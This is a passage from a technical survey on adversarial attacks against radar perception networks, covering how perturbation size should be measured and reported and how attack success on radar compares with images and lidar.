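The tests also left out velocity and cross-section, the attributes peculiar to radar. None of the three kinds of change targeted them, and the reported scores measure only whether the detectors find objects and how accurately they locate them, so a car detected in the right place at the wrong speed would count as correct.

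## How the size of a radar perturbation should be measured

An attack's success rate means little unless the size of the perturbation is also given, because an attacker who may change the data without limit can substitute a recording of another class and will always succeed. Zhou and colleagues moved radar points by up to 200 per cent of their distance. Ozbulak and colleagues, who had access to the network's weights, typically had to change a range-Doppler cell by only one grey level. Yang and Yang allowed changes of up to 16 levels in each colour of a spectrogram. These figures don't show which attack was the largest, because they are in different units and apply to different stages of the radar's processing.

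### What "small" means when nobody is looking

Limits on changes to photographs are meant to keep the changes too small for a person to notice. Yang and Yang used a common limit, 16/255, as a compromise between attack success and concealment, and their altered spectrograms look almost the same as the originals. In *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, Ma and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 levels and also based their argument on how the images look.

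Few people inspect such pictures, and they are hard to judge by eye. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that range-Doppler frames are much harder for people to interpret than photographs, and that a small change may make a frame invalid as data. *White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2023) describes a similar difficulty with networks that identify a radio transmitter by its hardware imperfections. People could barely see the difference between the original spectrogram and the altered one, so the researchers measured the power of the perturbation instead.

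If no person inspects the radar data, a perturbation could count as small when the original label is still correct, or when a software check would not detect it. A perturbation can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Replacing a recording of "swipe left" with a genuine recording of "thumb up" passes any check on single recordings, but makes the original label wrong. One absurd value in an empty corner of a map leaves the label correct, but even the simplest check for out-of-range values detects it. For a transmitter, "small" can also mean low in power, but overwriting a file requires no transmitted power.

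Researchers have gradually begun to base their perturbation limits on radar data. Yang and colleagues based theirs on the range of the signal in each activity, and Ozbulak and colleagues kept every cell within the range of genuine recordings. Guesmi and Alouani found that perturbations for their ultra-wideband radar contained frequencies outside the expected range of an echo, which a filter would remove, so they limited the perturbation's frequency band and duration as well as its amplitude. The radar works between 3 and 4 GHz, and its 660 samples span 86 nanoseconds. A signal within those limits has only about 170 independent values (twice the bandwidth times the duration), so a band limit can reduce the number of values an attacker can choose independently by about three quarters without lowering the amplitude.

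### Norms on the network's input, and decibels

A norm on the network's input works well for comparing attacks on one network with one kind of data. It needs no model of the radar, and the gradient is taken with respect to the same input values. But it is hard to interpret what those values mean.

Yang and Yang's spectrograms show power over a range of 80 dB. Suppose that the picture were grey, with brightness proportional to decibels. A limit of 16/255 would then allow a change of

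$$\frac{16}{255}\times 80\ \text{dB} \approx 5\ \text{dB}$$

in every pixel, or a factor of 3.2 in power. Raising a cell at the bottom of the scale by 5 dB adds about two hundred-millionths of the peak power. Lowering the peak itself by 5 dB removes more than two thirds of its power. The L-infinity norm gives both changes the same size.

Decibels are a sensible unit for cells that contain only noise. The power in such a spectrogram cell has a standard deviation of about 5.6 dB, so a 5 dB change is unremarkable. But noise makes a steady echo 30 dB above it fluctuate by only about 0.2 dB, so a 5 dB change to that echo is about 25 times as large as the fluctuation. Real echoes also vary as the target moves, so the ratio would usually be lower.

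A linear scale has the opposite fault, because a change that hardly affects a strong cell can raise a weak one by tens of decibels. It would be fairer to limit the change in each cell relative to how much that cell varies over repeated recordings of the same scene. This takes extra measurements, but only once for each radar and setting.

In a false-colour image, changing red, green and blue separately almost always produces a colour that corresponds to no power value, because a colour map with 256 entries uses only one in 65,536 of the colours that 8 bits per channel can represent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the change in a pixel loses its physical meaning because the colour map is non-linear. They instead report an average L2 size of 2.286, but an L2 norm of colour values has no more physical meaning than the largest change does.

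Software could restore the pixels' meaning by replacing each one with the nearest colour on the colour map. The attacker's allowance in decibels would then depend on the colour map. In the widely used "jet" map, each colour channel runs through its full range in a quarter of the scale, or 20 dB, so 16 levels correspond to about $16/255\times20 = 1.3$ dB, a quarter of the allowance on the grey scale.

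### Power relative to the signal or the noise

Researchers who attack radio receivers turned to power earlier. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a network that distinguishes 11 kinds of modulation from 128 complex samples. They proposed two ratios. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) divides the power of the perturbation by that of the signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) divides it by that of the noise. In decibels, the two differ by the signal-to-noise ratio:

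$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}$$

Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise, that is, if the PNR is at most 0 dB. Within that limit, their white-box attack could make the network misclassify every signal at all three noise levels they show.

Power ratios have since become common in this field. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) treats the PSR and the success rate as the two critical metrics of an attack. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025) uses the L2 norm because it represents power. The attack in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) rescales its perturbation to a set power ratio at every training step.

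The PSR works well when each recording contains one signal, as in most of these studies, but it is misleading for a street scene with several echoes. If a lorry's echo is 30 dB stronger than a pedestrian's, nearly all the signal power comes from the lorry. A perturbation 20 dB below the total is then still 10 dB above the pedestrian's echo and could hide it. A PSR for radar should therefore compare the perturbation with the echo of the object under attack.

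The PNR avoids this problem because noise does not depend on what is in the scene. The two ratios can lead to opposite judgements about whether a perturbation is small. In the FGSM attack on the hospital monitor, the perturbation for "turning on bed" was 16 dB below the signal but 15 dB above the fluctuation recorded in the empty room.

The main weakness of the PNR is that it describes an average sample. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) reasonably notes that a receiver is more likely to detect an attack as the PNR rises. But a very low PNR does not necessarily protect the attacker, because radar processing is designed to find signals far below the noise in each sample.

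### A tone below the noise

A frame of 128 chirps with 256 complex samples each has $N = 256\times128 = 32{,}768$ samples. If the noise has a power of 1 in each sample and an attacker adds a tone with a power of 0.001, the tone is 30 dB below the noise and easily meets Sadeghi and Larsson's criterion for imperceptibility.

Now compute the range-Doppler map. If the software divides the two-dimensional Fourier transform by $\sqrt N$, Parseval's relation states that the total energy stays the same:

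$$\sum_{n}|s_n|^2 = \sum_k |X_k|^2$$

The noise had the same power in every sample and still has a power of 1, on average, in every cell. The tone was spread over all the samples and now falls into a single cell, provided that its frequencies lie on the grid. All its energy is there:

$$N\times 0.001 \approx 32.8$$

The tone is now 15 dB above the noise, having gained $10\log_{10}N = 45$ dB relative to it, which engineers call the processing gain. Many radars apply a Hann window along both axes to suppress side lobes, which would reduce the gain by about 3.5 dB. With or without the window, a CFAR detector with a threshold of four times the background would very probably report a target.

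The table compares the tone with two other perturbations of the same energy. The changes are in units of the noise's root mean square.

| Perturbation | Energy relative to noise | Largest change in a sample | Largest change in a map cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | −30 dB | 0.032 | 5.7 |
| Spike in one sample | −30 dB | 5.7 | 0.032 |
| Equal amplitude in all samples, random phases | −30 dB | 0.032 | about 0.1 |

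An L-infinity limit of 0.05 on the samples would allow the tone and forbid the spike, while the same limit on the map would do the reverse. The L2 size, which is the square root of the energy, is the same for all three in both the samples and the map. Energy in the raw samples is therefore the best common measure for attacks on different kinds of radar data. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a false target from a faint haze, so a paper also needs to state the largest change in the map.

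Total energy also corrects for the length of the recording. A perturbation at a PNR of 0 dB in Sadeghi and Larsson's 128 samples has a total energy of 128 times the noise power in one sample. The tone, at −30 dB in 32,768 samples, has a total energy of 32.8 times the noise power in one sample. The tone is therefore a thousand times weaker by PNR but only about four times weaker by total energy.

What if the attacker edited a finished power map, with no samples behind it? Many sets of samples match the new map, but one of them lies closest to the original recording, namely the one that keeps the phase of every cell. If the software used no window or padding, the smallest change that would explain the edit has an energy of

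$$E = \sum_k\left(\sqrt{P'_k}-\sqrt{P_k}\right)^2$$

where $P_k$ and $P'_k$ are the old and new powers. By this formula, raising every cell of an empty map by 5 dB amounts to a perturbation about 2 dB below the noise. So a limit of 5 dB on every cell of a range-Doppler map is close to Sadeghi and Larsson's criterion as long as the map is empty. Strong echoes change the result, because 5 dB on a peak takes far more energy. The formula doesn't carry over to overlapping spectrograms, since an edited spectrogram usually matches no signal exactly.

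### Measuring after the radar's own processing

*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) limits the change to the raw samples and then checks the result after processing. The attacker is a jammer that sends false echoes, and the target network tries to recognise which of ten types of jamming it receives. The attack may change the real and imaginary parts of each sample by up to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. In tests across nine networks, the attack fooled networks it was not computed on 67 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for the best rival attack. All the data were simulated.

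Xing and colleagues pass the altered signal through a matched filter, which correlates it with the transmitted waveform to concentrate each pulse into a peak. They measure how much the highest peak falls and how much the average power away from the peaks rises. A large drop in the peak would spoil the false echoes, and a large rise in power elsewhere could disrupt the CFAR detector. They report no loss at the peak and a rise within the detector's tolerance.

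This is a better justification than visual similarity. For a single pulse that fills the scale, however, the limit of 0.05 nearly guarantees a small change in the peak. The perturbation can reach at most 7 per cent of the pulse's amplitude in any sample, so even perfect alignment would change the peak by no more than about 0.6 dB. The rise in average power is more informative, but it would not reveal a concentrated perturbation. In the range-Doppler example, the tone raises the average power of the map by 0.004 dB but produces a false target 15 dB above the noise. Checking the largest cell as well would detect such a perturbation.

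Xing and colleagues also state that their limit of 0.05 keeps the perturbation within the radar's quantisation noise, but whether it does depends on the converter. An 8-bit converter divides the scale from −1 to 1 into steps of 0.008, so 0.05 is more than six steps, and many more with a finer converter.

### Distance between samples of one class

In their attacks on activity recognition, Xie and colleagues based the threshold on the distance between samples of the same class. This is appealing because a change as large as the difference between two genuine recordings of squats seems compatible with a squat. The threshold can also be used with any format, including voxel counts, for which decibels and noise power make little sense.

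However, genuine recordings differ in many ways that do not matter, and the differences add up. Two recordings of the same gesture, 504,000 cells long, might differ only by independent noise with a standard deviation of one grey level in each. Their L2 distance would be

$$\sqrt2\times\frac{1}{255}\times\sqrt{504{,}000}\approx 3.9$$

The typical white-box BIM perturbation against the 3D-CNN had a size of 0.79, so this threshold would allow perturbations five times as large as the attacker needed.

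The threshold can be even looser for voxels. If two recordings of squats have 1,200 points each and share no occupied voxels, they differ in 2,400 voxels. An attacker allowed to change that many could delete every genuine point and place 1,200 others anywhere in the room, including in the pattern of another activity.

Aligning the recordings in time and position, then using the distance to the nearest sample of the same class, would tighten the threshold. The threshold should also stay well below the distance to the nearest sample of another class, or the original label may no longer be correct. Even then, it limits only the size of the perturbation, and a squat recording moved the same distance in another direction may be nothing like a squat.

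### Detectability by a statistical test

A detector built to distinguish altered data from clean data is a more direct replacement for the human eye. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (2026) reports how well such detection works on camera images. For each of seven perturbation strengths, it gives the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random altered input higher than a random clean one. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. The paper also reports the share of altered inputs detected across all strengths when 5 per cent of clean inputs are wrongly flagged.

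In experiments on road scenes, the test detected adversarial attacks better as they grew stronger. It barely detected weak ordinary disturbances, with an AUROC near 50 per cent, but these did not harm the object detector either. A useful measure of size should behave in roughly this way, counting harmless changes as small and harmful ones as large.

Detectability has no units, so it would allow comparisons between perturbations of a spectrogram and a point cloud, but the result depends on the test used. The tone shows how much the result can differ between two simple tests, assuming the recording otherwise contains only noise of known power.

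- A test of the total energy looks for a rise of 32.8 over a background of 32,768. The background itself varies with a standard deviation of 181, so the AUROC is about 55 per cent, little better than a coin toss.
- A test of the strongest cell in the range-Doppler map has an AUROC above 99 per cent, because noise alone rarely produces a cell that strong.

Neither test detects the third perturbation in the table, which has random phases. But a defender who has a copy of the pattern can correlate it with the recording, which gives the same 45 dB of gain and detects the perturbation almost every time. This matters for universal perturbations, which stay the same from one recording to the next. If the attacker computes a new perturbation for each recording, the defender has no copy to correlate with it.

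"Undetectable" has to refer to a named test with a stated false-alarm rate. The test should use the radar's processing gain, and the attacker should know about the test and try to evade it. Otherwise a weak test will make a large perturbation look small.

### Mixed units in point clouds

A radar detection has a distance in metres, an angle in degrees, a velocity in metres per second and a cross-section in decibels. An ordinary L2 norm adds the squares of all these changes as if they were in the same unit. Dividing each change by the measurement error of its attribute removes the units:

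$$D = \sqrt{\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{\Delta r_i}{\sigma_r}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta\theta_i}{\sigma_\theta}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta v_i}{\sigma_v}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\Delta q_i}{\sigma_q}\right)^2\right]}$$

Here $r$, $\theta$, $v$ and $q$ are the distance, azimuth, velocity and cross-section of point $i$, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of repeated measurements of the same object.

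Suppose that a radar's measurement errors are 0.1 m in range, 1 degree in angle, 0.1 m/s in velocity and 2 dB in cross-section, and that an attacker changes one point's range by 0.2 m, its velocity by 0.3 m/s and its cross-section by 1 dB. The unscaled norm is 1.06, and the cross-section accounts for 88 per cent of the sum of squares. With velocity in kilometres per hour, the norm would be 1.49. Dividing each change by its error gives 2, 3 and 0.5, and a norm of 3.6 whatever the units. The cross-section, which the radar measures poorly, then accounts for only 2 per cent of the sum of squares.

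The formula uses distance and angle because the error in a point's position is larger sideways than along the line of sight. At 50 m, an error of one degree is 0.87 m sideways. Moving a point half a metre sideways is therefore a change of only 0.6 times the error in angle, while moving it half a metre towards the radar is a change of five times the error in distance. Errors also differ from point to point, since a radar measures a strong echo more precisely than a weak one, so a careful study would use a separate $\sigma$ for each point.

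Changes that are small at each point can be large together. If an attacker adds 0.1 m/s to all 20 detections of a car, each velocity changes by only its measurement error. But the average of 20 independent measurements has an error $\sqrt{20}$ times smaller, so the car's average velocity changes by 4.5 times its error. The total $D$ reflects this (it is also 4.5), but a limit on each point alone does not. Neither measures whether the attributes are still consistent with each other, such as whether the velocities of a rigid car fit one motion.

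Added and deleted points require separate counts. A deleted point has no new value to compare with the old one, so any size assigned to the deletion in metres or errors would be arbitrary. The Chamfer distance, common for dense point clouds, does not need these counts because it measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. However, it stays close to zero when an attacker adds a copy of each of a car's 20 detections a few centimetres away, even though this doubles the number of detections.

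The number of points an attack adds or deletes should also be compared with the radar's normal rate of additions and losses. Recording a still scene gives that rate, because weak detections come and go between frames even when nothing moves. Deleting a point whose echo was 1 dB above the detection threshold imitates this normal variation, but deleting one 20 dB above it does not. A paper can distinguish the two cases by listing how far the deleted points stood above the threshold.

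### What a paper should report

A paper should first specify the exact array that the attacker changed, including its dimensions, its position in the processing chain, and whether its values are linear or in decibels. If the array is a picture, the paper should also give the colour map and the range of the scale. If a transform produced the array, the paper should give the transform's scaling, window and padding. Readers need these details to convert a limit such as 0.1 or 16/255 into power.

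A paper should then give the sizes the perturbations reached, which may be well below the limit. Ozbulak and colleagues set a good example by reporting median L2 and L-infinity sizes with interquartile ranges, though only for successful attempts. For samples and complex maps, a paper should give the total energy relative to the noise power in one sample, and the largest change in the map relative to its noise, as well as the norms. The equivalent figures for point clouds are the error-scaled total, the largest change to any point, and the numbers of points added and deleted, given alongside the original number.

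Comparing a perturbation with random noise of the same size shows whether using the gradient made it more harmful. Sadeghi and Larsson compared their universal perturbations with Gaussian noise of equal power and found the perturbations much more damaging. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) includes noise controls over a range of magnitudes. It also tests adding noise after the perturbation. When enough was added, two attacks did no more harm than ordinary noise, while PGD remained effective. A perturbation's size is therefore not a measure of how easily later noise will erase its effect.

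Reporting results at one limit is rarely enough, because readers may want to compare the attack with another at a different size. Yang and Yang tested limits of 8/255, 12/255, 16/255, 20/255 and 32/255, and the average targeted success rates, including attacks on the source network, were 21, 30, 35, 40 and 42 per cent. These results show that doubling the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 added 14 percentage points, while doubling it again added only 7.

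A paper that compares two representations, such as spectrograms and cadence-velocity diagrams, should limit the perturbation's size at a stage both share, ideally the raw samples, and compute both gradients back to that stage.

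## How attack success compares with images and lidar

Published results do not show that radar networks are easier or harder to fool than image and lidar networks. White-box attacks on undefended classifiers succeed nearly every time on most kinds of data, so their success rates cannot be used to rank the sensors. Success rates for transfer attacks, universal perturbations and attacks on object detectors vary widely, but at least as much with the attack and the network as with the sensor.

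### Attacks on photographs

An ordinary image classifier has almost no resistance to a white-box attack. *PRBench* (2025) includes a network trained without defences on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network labelled 66 per cent of the photographs correctly before the attack and none afterwards.

Networks trained to resist attacks do much better. Researchers usually test them with AutoAttack, a fixed series of attacks, and count a network as fooled if any one of them succeeds. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven defended ImageNet classifiers labelled 70 to 79 per cent of clean photographs correctly, and 39 to 54 per cent of attacked ones when no pixel value could change by more than 4/255. A stronger network in *VanillaBench* (2026) scored 79 per cent on clean photographs and 62 per cent under attack.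 On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the defended networks in *Auto-ART* (2026) scored between 43 and 71 per cent under attack with a limit of 8/255.

The eleven ImageNet classifiers were 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Czerkawski and colleagues tested their spectrogram networks with only 20 steps of PGD, so their figures for defended radar networks probably overstate robustness somewhat.

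Targeted attacks on photographs are just as reliable when the attacker has the model's weights. *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports 98 per cent success on two ImageNet networks, averaged over eight chosen labels. When a perturbation is made on one network and used against another, targeted success depends heavily on the method. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, the best version in *Everywhere Attack* (2025) produced the chosen label 49.7 per cent of the time on average. But with VGG16 as the source network and the ordinary cross-entropy loss, attacks succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time, and the new method raised this only to 10.2 per cent. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) reports that its method of fine-tuning a finished perturbation roughly quadrupled the success of a cross-entropy attack from DenseNet121 to VGG16, to 50.3 per cent.

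Untargeted transfer varies as much. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) compares dozens of attacks computed on the same ResNet-50. One fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, in 15 per cent of attempts, and another in 91 per cent. Ozbulak and colleagues used plain BIM and Carlini–Wagner attacks to test transfer on radar gestures, so their low rates may be due more to the methods of 2021 than to any property of radar.

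### Attacks on lidar and other point clouds

The first attacks on 3D point clouds were also highly successful. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Xiang, Qi and Li reported that more than 99 per cent of their targeted attacks on PointNet succeeded. The network sorted clean computer models of single objects into 40 classes, which is an easier setting for an attacker than a street scanned by a moving car.

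Recent work on lidar concentrates on object detectors. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, attacked eight detectors on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with cars, pedestrians and cyclists. On average, the detectors kept 47 per cent of their mean average precision (mAP) when the attack moved points by up to 10 cm, 62 per cent when it deleted 2 per cent of the points, and 82 per cent when it added 164 points.

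Individual detectors vary widely around these averages. When points moved by 10 cm, Voxel-RCNN kept 80 per cent of its mAP and PointPillar only 7 per cent. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) reports newer tests that closely match these results for two of the detectors. On KITTI, SECOND kept 65 per cent and PointPillar 11 per cent.

Attack success depends on the direction in which points move as well as the distance. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) changed lidar points by simple rules, without gradients. Six detectors withstood random points moving in random directions, but none withstood all the stronger changes, the first of which moved random points towards the centre of the object.

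Some of the apparent robustness comes from attacks that did not work properly. A detector such as SECOND averages the points in each voxel, so all the points in a voxel have the same gradient and move together. Moved points may also cross into other voxels, which the gradient does not account for. With a limit of 7 cm, the attack of Zhang and colleagues improved SECOND's mAP by 3 per cent once the moved points were sorted into voxels again. At 10 cm, SECOND kept 94 per cent of its mAP under the attack, but only 71 per cent when the points were moved in the opposite direction, which should have helped the detector.

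Perturbations computed on other networks did more damage. Those from PointRCNN, which processes the points directly, left SECOND with 50 per cent of its mAP, and those from a network for a different task, labelling every point in the scene, left as little as 42 per cent. An attacker who has the weights should do at least as well as one who lacks them, so the white-box result overstates SECOND's robustness. The activity networks of Xie and colleagues also use voxels, so an attack on them could fail in the same way.

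Similar caution applies to the segmentation tests of Gkillas and colleagues. They attacked a network that labels every lidar point, limiting both a white-box and a black-box attack to a maximum change of 0.3. The white-box attack, PGD, reduced the network's score from 64.7 to 38.3, while the black-box attack, a random search without gradients, reduced it to 19.5. PGD took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the limit, so a value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction.

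Studies also measure success in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare. In *LiDAttack*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) designed a black-box attack that adds a few points near an object, and report success rates of up to 90 per cent. When Gkillas and colleagues used a version of it to add 20 points per target, SECOND's mAP fell from 70.4 to 52.5, a relative loss of 25 per cent. The first figure is the share of objects hidden or mislabelled, while the second is the share of mAP lost. The detectors and settings also differed.

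Attacks with physical objects need a separate comparison because they are limited by the object's size and position rather than by how much the data may change. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that hid a car from a lidar detector 80 per cent of the time when simulated on the car's roof. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, simulated water mist and smoke around cars and fooled most detectors in over 80 per cent of cases. For radar, the panels in *TileMask* hid a car in 92 per cent of simulated frames. These rates are similar, but there is no common measure of size for a rooftop object and a set of metal tiles.

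### The results side by side

For untargeted attacks on classifiers, the table gives the share of correct answers that the attack made wrong, $1 - A_{\text{attacked}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A$ is accuracy, which makes networks with different clean accuracy easier to compare. For targeted attacks, it gives the share of attempts that produced the chosen label, and for detectors, the share of mAP lost. A dash means no comparable limit is available.

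| Data and source | Classes | Goal | Attacker | Limit | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, hospital monitor (Yang and colleagues) | 4 | Any wrong label | White-box | 1.7–25.4 converter units | 55 |
| Radar, activity spectrograms (Czerkawski and colleagues) | 6 | Any wrong label | White-box | 0.1 per value | 100 |
| Radar, cadence-velocity diagrams (Czerkawski and colleagues) | 6 | Any wrong label | White-box | 0.1 per value | 34–68 |
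| Photographs, undefended (*PRBench*) | 200 | Any wrong label | White-box | – | 100 |
| Photographs, defended (*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*) | 1,000 | Any wrong label | White-box | 4/255 | 29–48 |
| Radar, gestures (Ozbulak and colleagues) | 6 | Chosen label | White-box | One second of BIM | 100 |
| Radar, gait (Yang and Yang) | 6 | Chosen label | White-box | 16/255 | 99 |
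| 3D shapes (Xiang, Qi and Li) | 40 | Chosen label | White-box | – | Over 99 |
| Photographs (*Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*) | 1,000 | Chosen label | White-box | – | 98 |
| Radar, gestures (Ozbulak and colleagues) | 6 | Chosen label | Transfer | One second of BIM | 13–79 |
| Radar, gait (Yang and Yang) | 6 | Chosen label | Transfer | 16/255 | 25 |
| Photographs (*Everywhere Attack*) | 1,000 | Chosen label | Transfer | 16/255 | 50 |
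| Radar, raw gesture samples (Valtl and Issakov) | 8 | Any wrong label | Universal | – | At least 83 |
| Radar, ultra-wideband echoes (Guesmi and Alouani) | 4 | Any wrong label | Universal | 0.02 per sample | 89 |
| Radar, activities (Xie and colleagues) | 5 and 14 | Chosen label | Universal | Distance within a class | Over 90 |
| Photographs, CIFAR-10 (*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025)) | 10 | Chosen label | Universal, transfer | – | 97 |
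| Photographs, ImageNet (*One Surrogate to Fool Them All*) | 1,000 | Chosen label | Universal, transfer | – | 67 |
| Lidar, points moved (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Lower mAP | White-box | 10 cm | 53 |
| Lidar, points moved (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Lower mAP | Transfer from PointRCNN | 10 cm | 42 |
| Lidar, points deleted (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Lower mAP | White-box | 2% of points | 38 |
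| Lidar, points added (Zhang and colleagues) | 3 | Lower mAP | White-box | 164 points | 18 |
| Radar points beside a camera (Zhou and colleagues) | 10 | Lower mAP | No gradients | 200% of distance | 4–8 |

Every targeted white-box attack succeeds 98 to 100 per cent of the time. The untargeted attacks on the hospital monitor and the cadence-velocity diagrams appear to be exceptions to this high success rate, but there are specific reasons to suspect that those attacks were weak.

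Yang and Yang's gait experiment allows the closest comparison between radar and photographs. Both it and *Everywhere Attack* tested targeted transfer with a limit of 16/255 and steps of 2/255, and both used ResNet50, DenseNet121 and VGG16. Over all pairs of networks, success on gait was about half that on photographs. But between general image networks alone, it was 46 per cent, close to the 50 per cent for photographs. The gap therefore seems to come mainly from the networks designed for radar, which are built differently.

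The detector rows can't be used to compare sensors. The lidar attackers used gradients to aim for the most harmful change, whereas Zhou and colleagues altered radar points without gradients, and the radar detectors could still rely on a clear camera image.

### What confounds the comparison

The radar classifiers in the table choose among 4 to 14 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. A perturbation that just made a network answer at random would produce the attacker's chosen label one time in six with six gaits, but one time in a thousand on ImageNet. The 25 per cent success on gait is therefore less impressive than it looks beside the 50 per cent on photographs. Subtracting the full 17 points expected from random answers would overcorrect, because a failed transfer often leaves the original label in place. Reporting the untargeted success of the same perturbations would show how many of them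 changed the label at all.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* shows this effect in photographs. Its universal targeted attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 67 per cent on ImageNet, where many labels, such as "hen" and "rooster", are nearly the same. The chosen label was among the network's five highest-scoring answers on ImageNet 95 per cent of the time, so most of the failed attacks came close and might have succeeded against a network with only a few dissimilar classes. The success of Xie and colleagues with 5 and 14 activities is therefore more comparable to the CIFAR-10 result, though their attacker did not have to rely on transfer.

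Small test sets make attack success rates less precise. If an attack succeeds half the time on 1,000 independent photographs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. On 21 independent trials, the number Yang and colleagues used to test the hospital monitor, it is 11 points. Yang and Yang's attack succeeded more often on separate recordings, so some of radar's apparent weakness may come from a shortage of training recordings.

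Most of the radar networks have no defences, whereas the image rows include networks that benefit from years of work on robust training. Comparing an undefended spectrogram network with a defended ImageNet network would make radar look much more vulnerable than images, but comparing two undefended networks shows no difference. Czerkawski and colleagues defended their spectrogram networks with adversarial training, and PGD still made 52 to 75 per cent of the correct answers wrong. The defended ImageNet networks lost 29 to 48 per cent, but they were trained on over a million photographs, while the radar networks were trained on 876 recordings.

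A limit of 16/255 means something different for image brightness than for radar values in decibels. Percentages of points are also hard to compare between sensors. Deleting 2 per cent of the points removes 2,000 from a lidar scan of 100,000, enough to erase several cars, but only four from a set of 200 radar detections.

### Do sparsity, velocity or low resolution matter?

The argument that sparse data are safer rests on the attacker's advantage over random noise, which grows with the number of values that change together. Suppose that a network averages a linear feature over the $n$ points of a car, and that the attacker moves every point by $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction. Compared with independent measurement errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantage is about

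$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt n$$

When $\epsilon$ equals $\sigma$, this is 45 for a car with 2,000 lidar points and 4.5 for one with 20 radar detections. By this reasoning, a network trained on radar has already had to tolerate much larger disturbances, relative to the changes an attacker can make, than one trained on lidar.

The lidar results, however, suggest that sparser point clouds are easier to attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated their attacks on Waymo, a driving data set with denser scans than KITTI, and found the detectors more robust. When points moved by 10 cm, the PDV detector kept 62 per cent of its mAP on KITTI and 84 per cent on Waymo. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the point clouds. But Waymo also differs from KITTI in its scenes and amount of training data, and the limit on point movement was set in centimetres rather than multiples of the noise.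 Thinning the Waymo scans and retraining the detectors would have isolated the effect of density. Objects with few points are also more vulnerable to the deletion of single points.

Velocity measurements could protect a detector that checks whether the points on a car are consistent with a single motion. However, a network does not make that check just because it receives velocity as an input. White-box attacks on gesture maps and gait spectrograms succeed almost every time, even though these inputs consist largely of velocity information.

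Giving a network more information about each point can make it more vulnerable to attack. Zhang and colleagues tested PointPillar with different input features for each lidar point. With only coordinates and reflected intensity, it kept 64 per cent of its mAP under the 10 cm attack. When it also received each point's offset from the centre of its grid column and from the average of the points there, it kept 7 per cent. These offsets are small, so a 10 cm movement can change them completely. The result may not apply to radar velocity, which is measured separately and need not change when a point moves.

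Low resolution may weaken radar because a blurred target has less detail to distinguish its class, so a smaller change can alter its classification. The difference between KITTI and Waymo fits this argument as well as it fits the one about density. The resolution of the network's own grid seems to matter less. Zhang and colleagues varied the width of PointPillar's columns from 8 to 20 cm, and the model kept between 2 and 8 per cent of its mAP, with no clear trend. SECOND appeared more robust with coarse voxels than with fine ones, but its gradients are unreliable. Neither test changed the data the sensor recorded.

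### The nearest existing study

Zhou and colleagues come closest to comparing the sensors on the same scenes. They used nuScenes, which contains synchronised camera, radar and lidar data, and disturbed either the camera images or the radar points given to five fusion networks. The strongest Gaussian blur reduced the mAP of the two object detectors by a quarter, while the largest errors in radar distance reduced it by 4 to 8 per cent.

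Each detector's clean mAP differs between the camera and radar tests (0.473 and 0.575 for CRN), so the two losses in mAP are measured from different baselines. One of the depth-estimation networks has the same baseline in both tests, an average error of 2.04 m on clean data. Blurring the image raised its error to 10.5 m, and tripling the radar distances raised it to 2.3 m.

This measures how much a fusion network depends on each sensor, not how easily a network using only that sensor can be fooled. There is also no common scale for comparing the blur with the radar errors. Zhou and colleagues did not attack the lidar data.

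### A fair experiment

A fair experiment could train a separate detector for each sensor on the same nuScenes frames. K-Radar, which includes camera and lidar recordings of the same scenes, would also allow an attack on the full radar tensor. The detectors should have a similar number of weights and share the final stage that turns features into boxes. The earlier stages have to differ because the data do, so the experiment should test several designs for each sensor. Otherwise the outcome might depend on a peculiarity of one design, such as PointPillar's offsets.

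The attacker's goal should be the same for every sensor, such as hiding a particular car. The comparison should count only cars that all the detectors find in clean data. Otherwise, a radar detector that misses many distant cars would be tested mostly on nearby, obvious ones, which are harder to hide.

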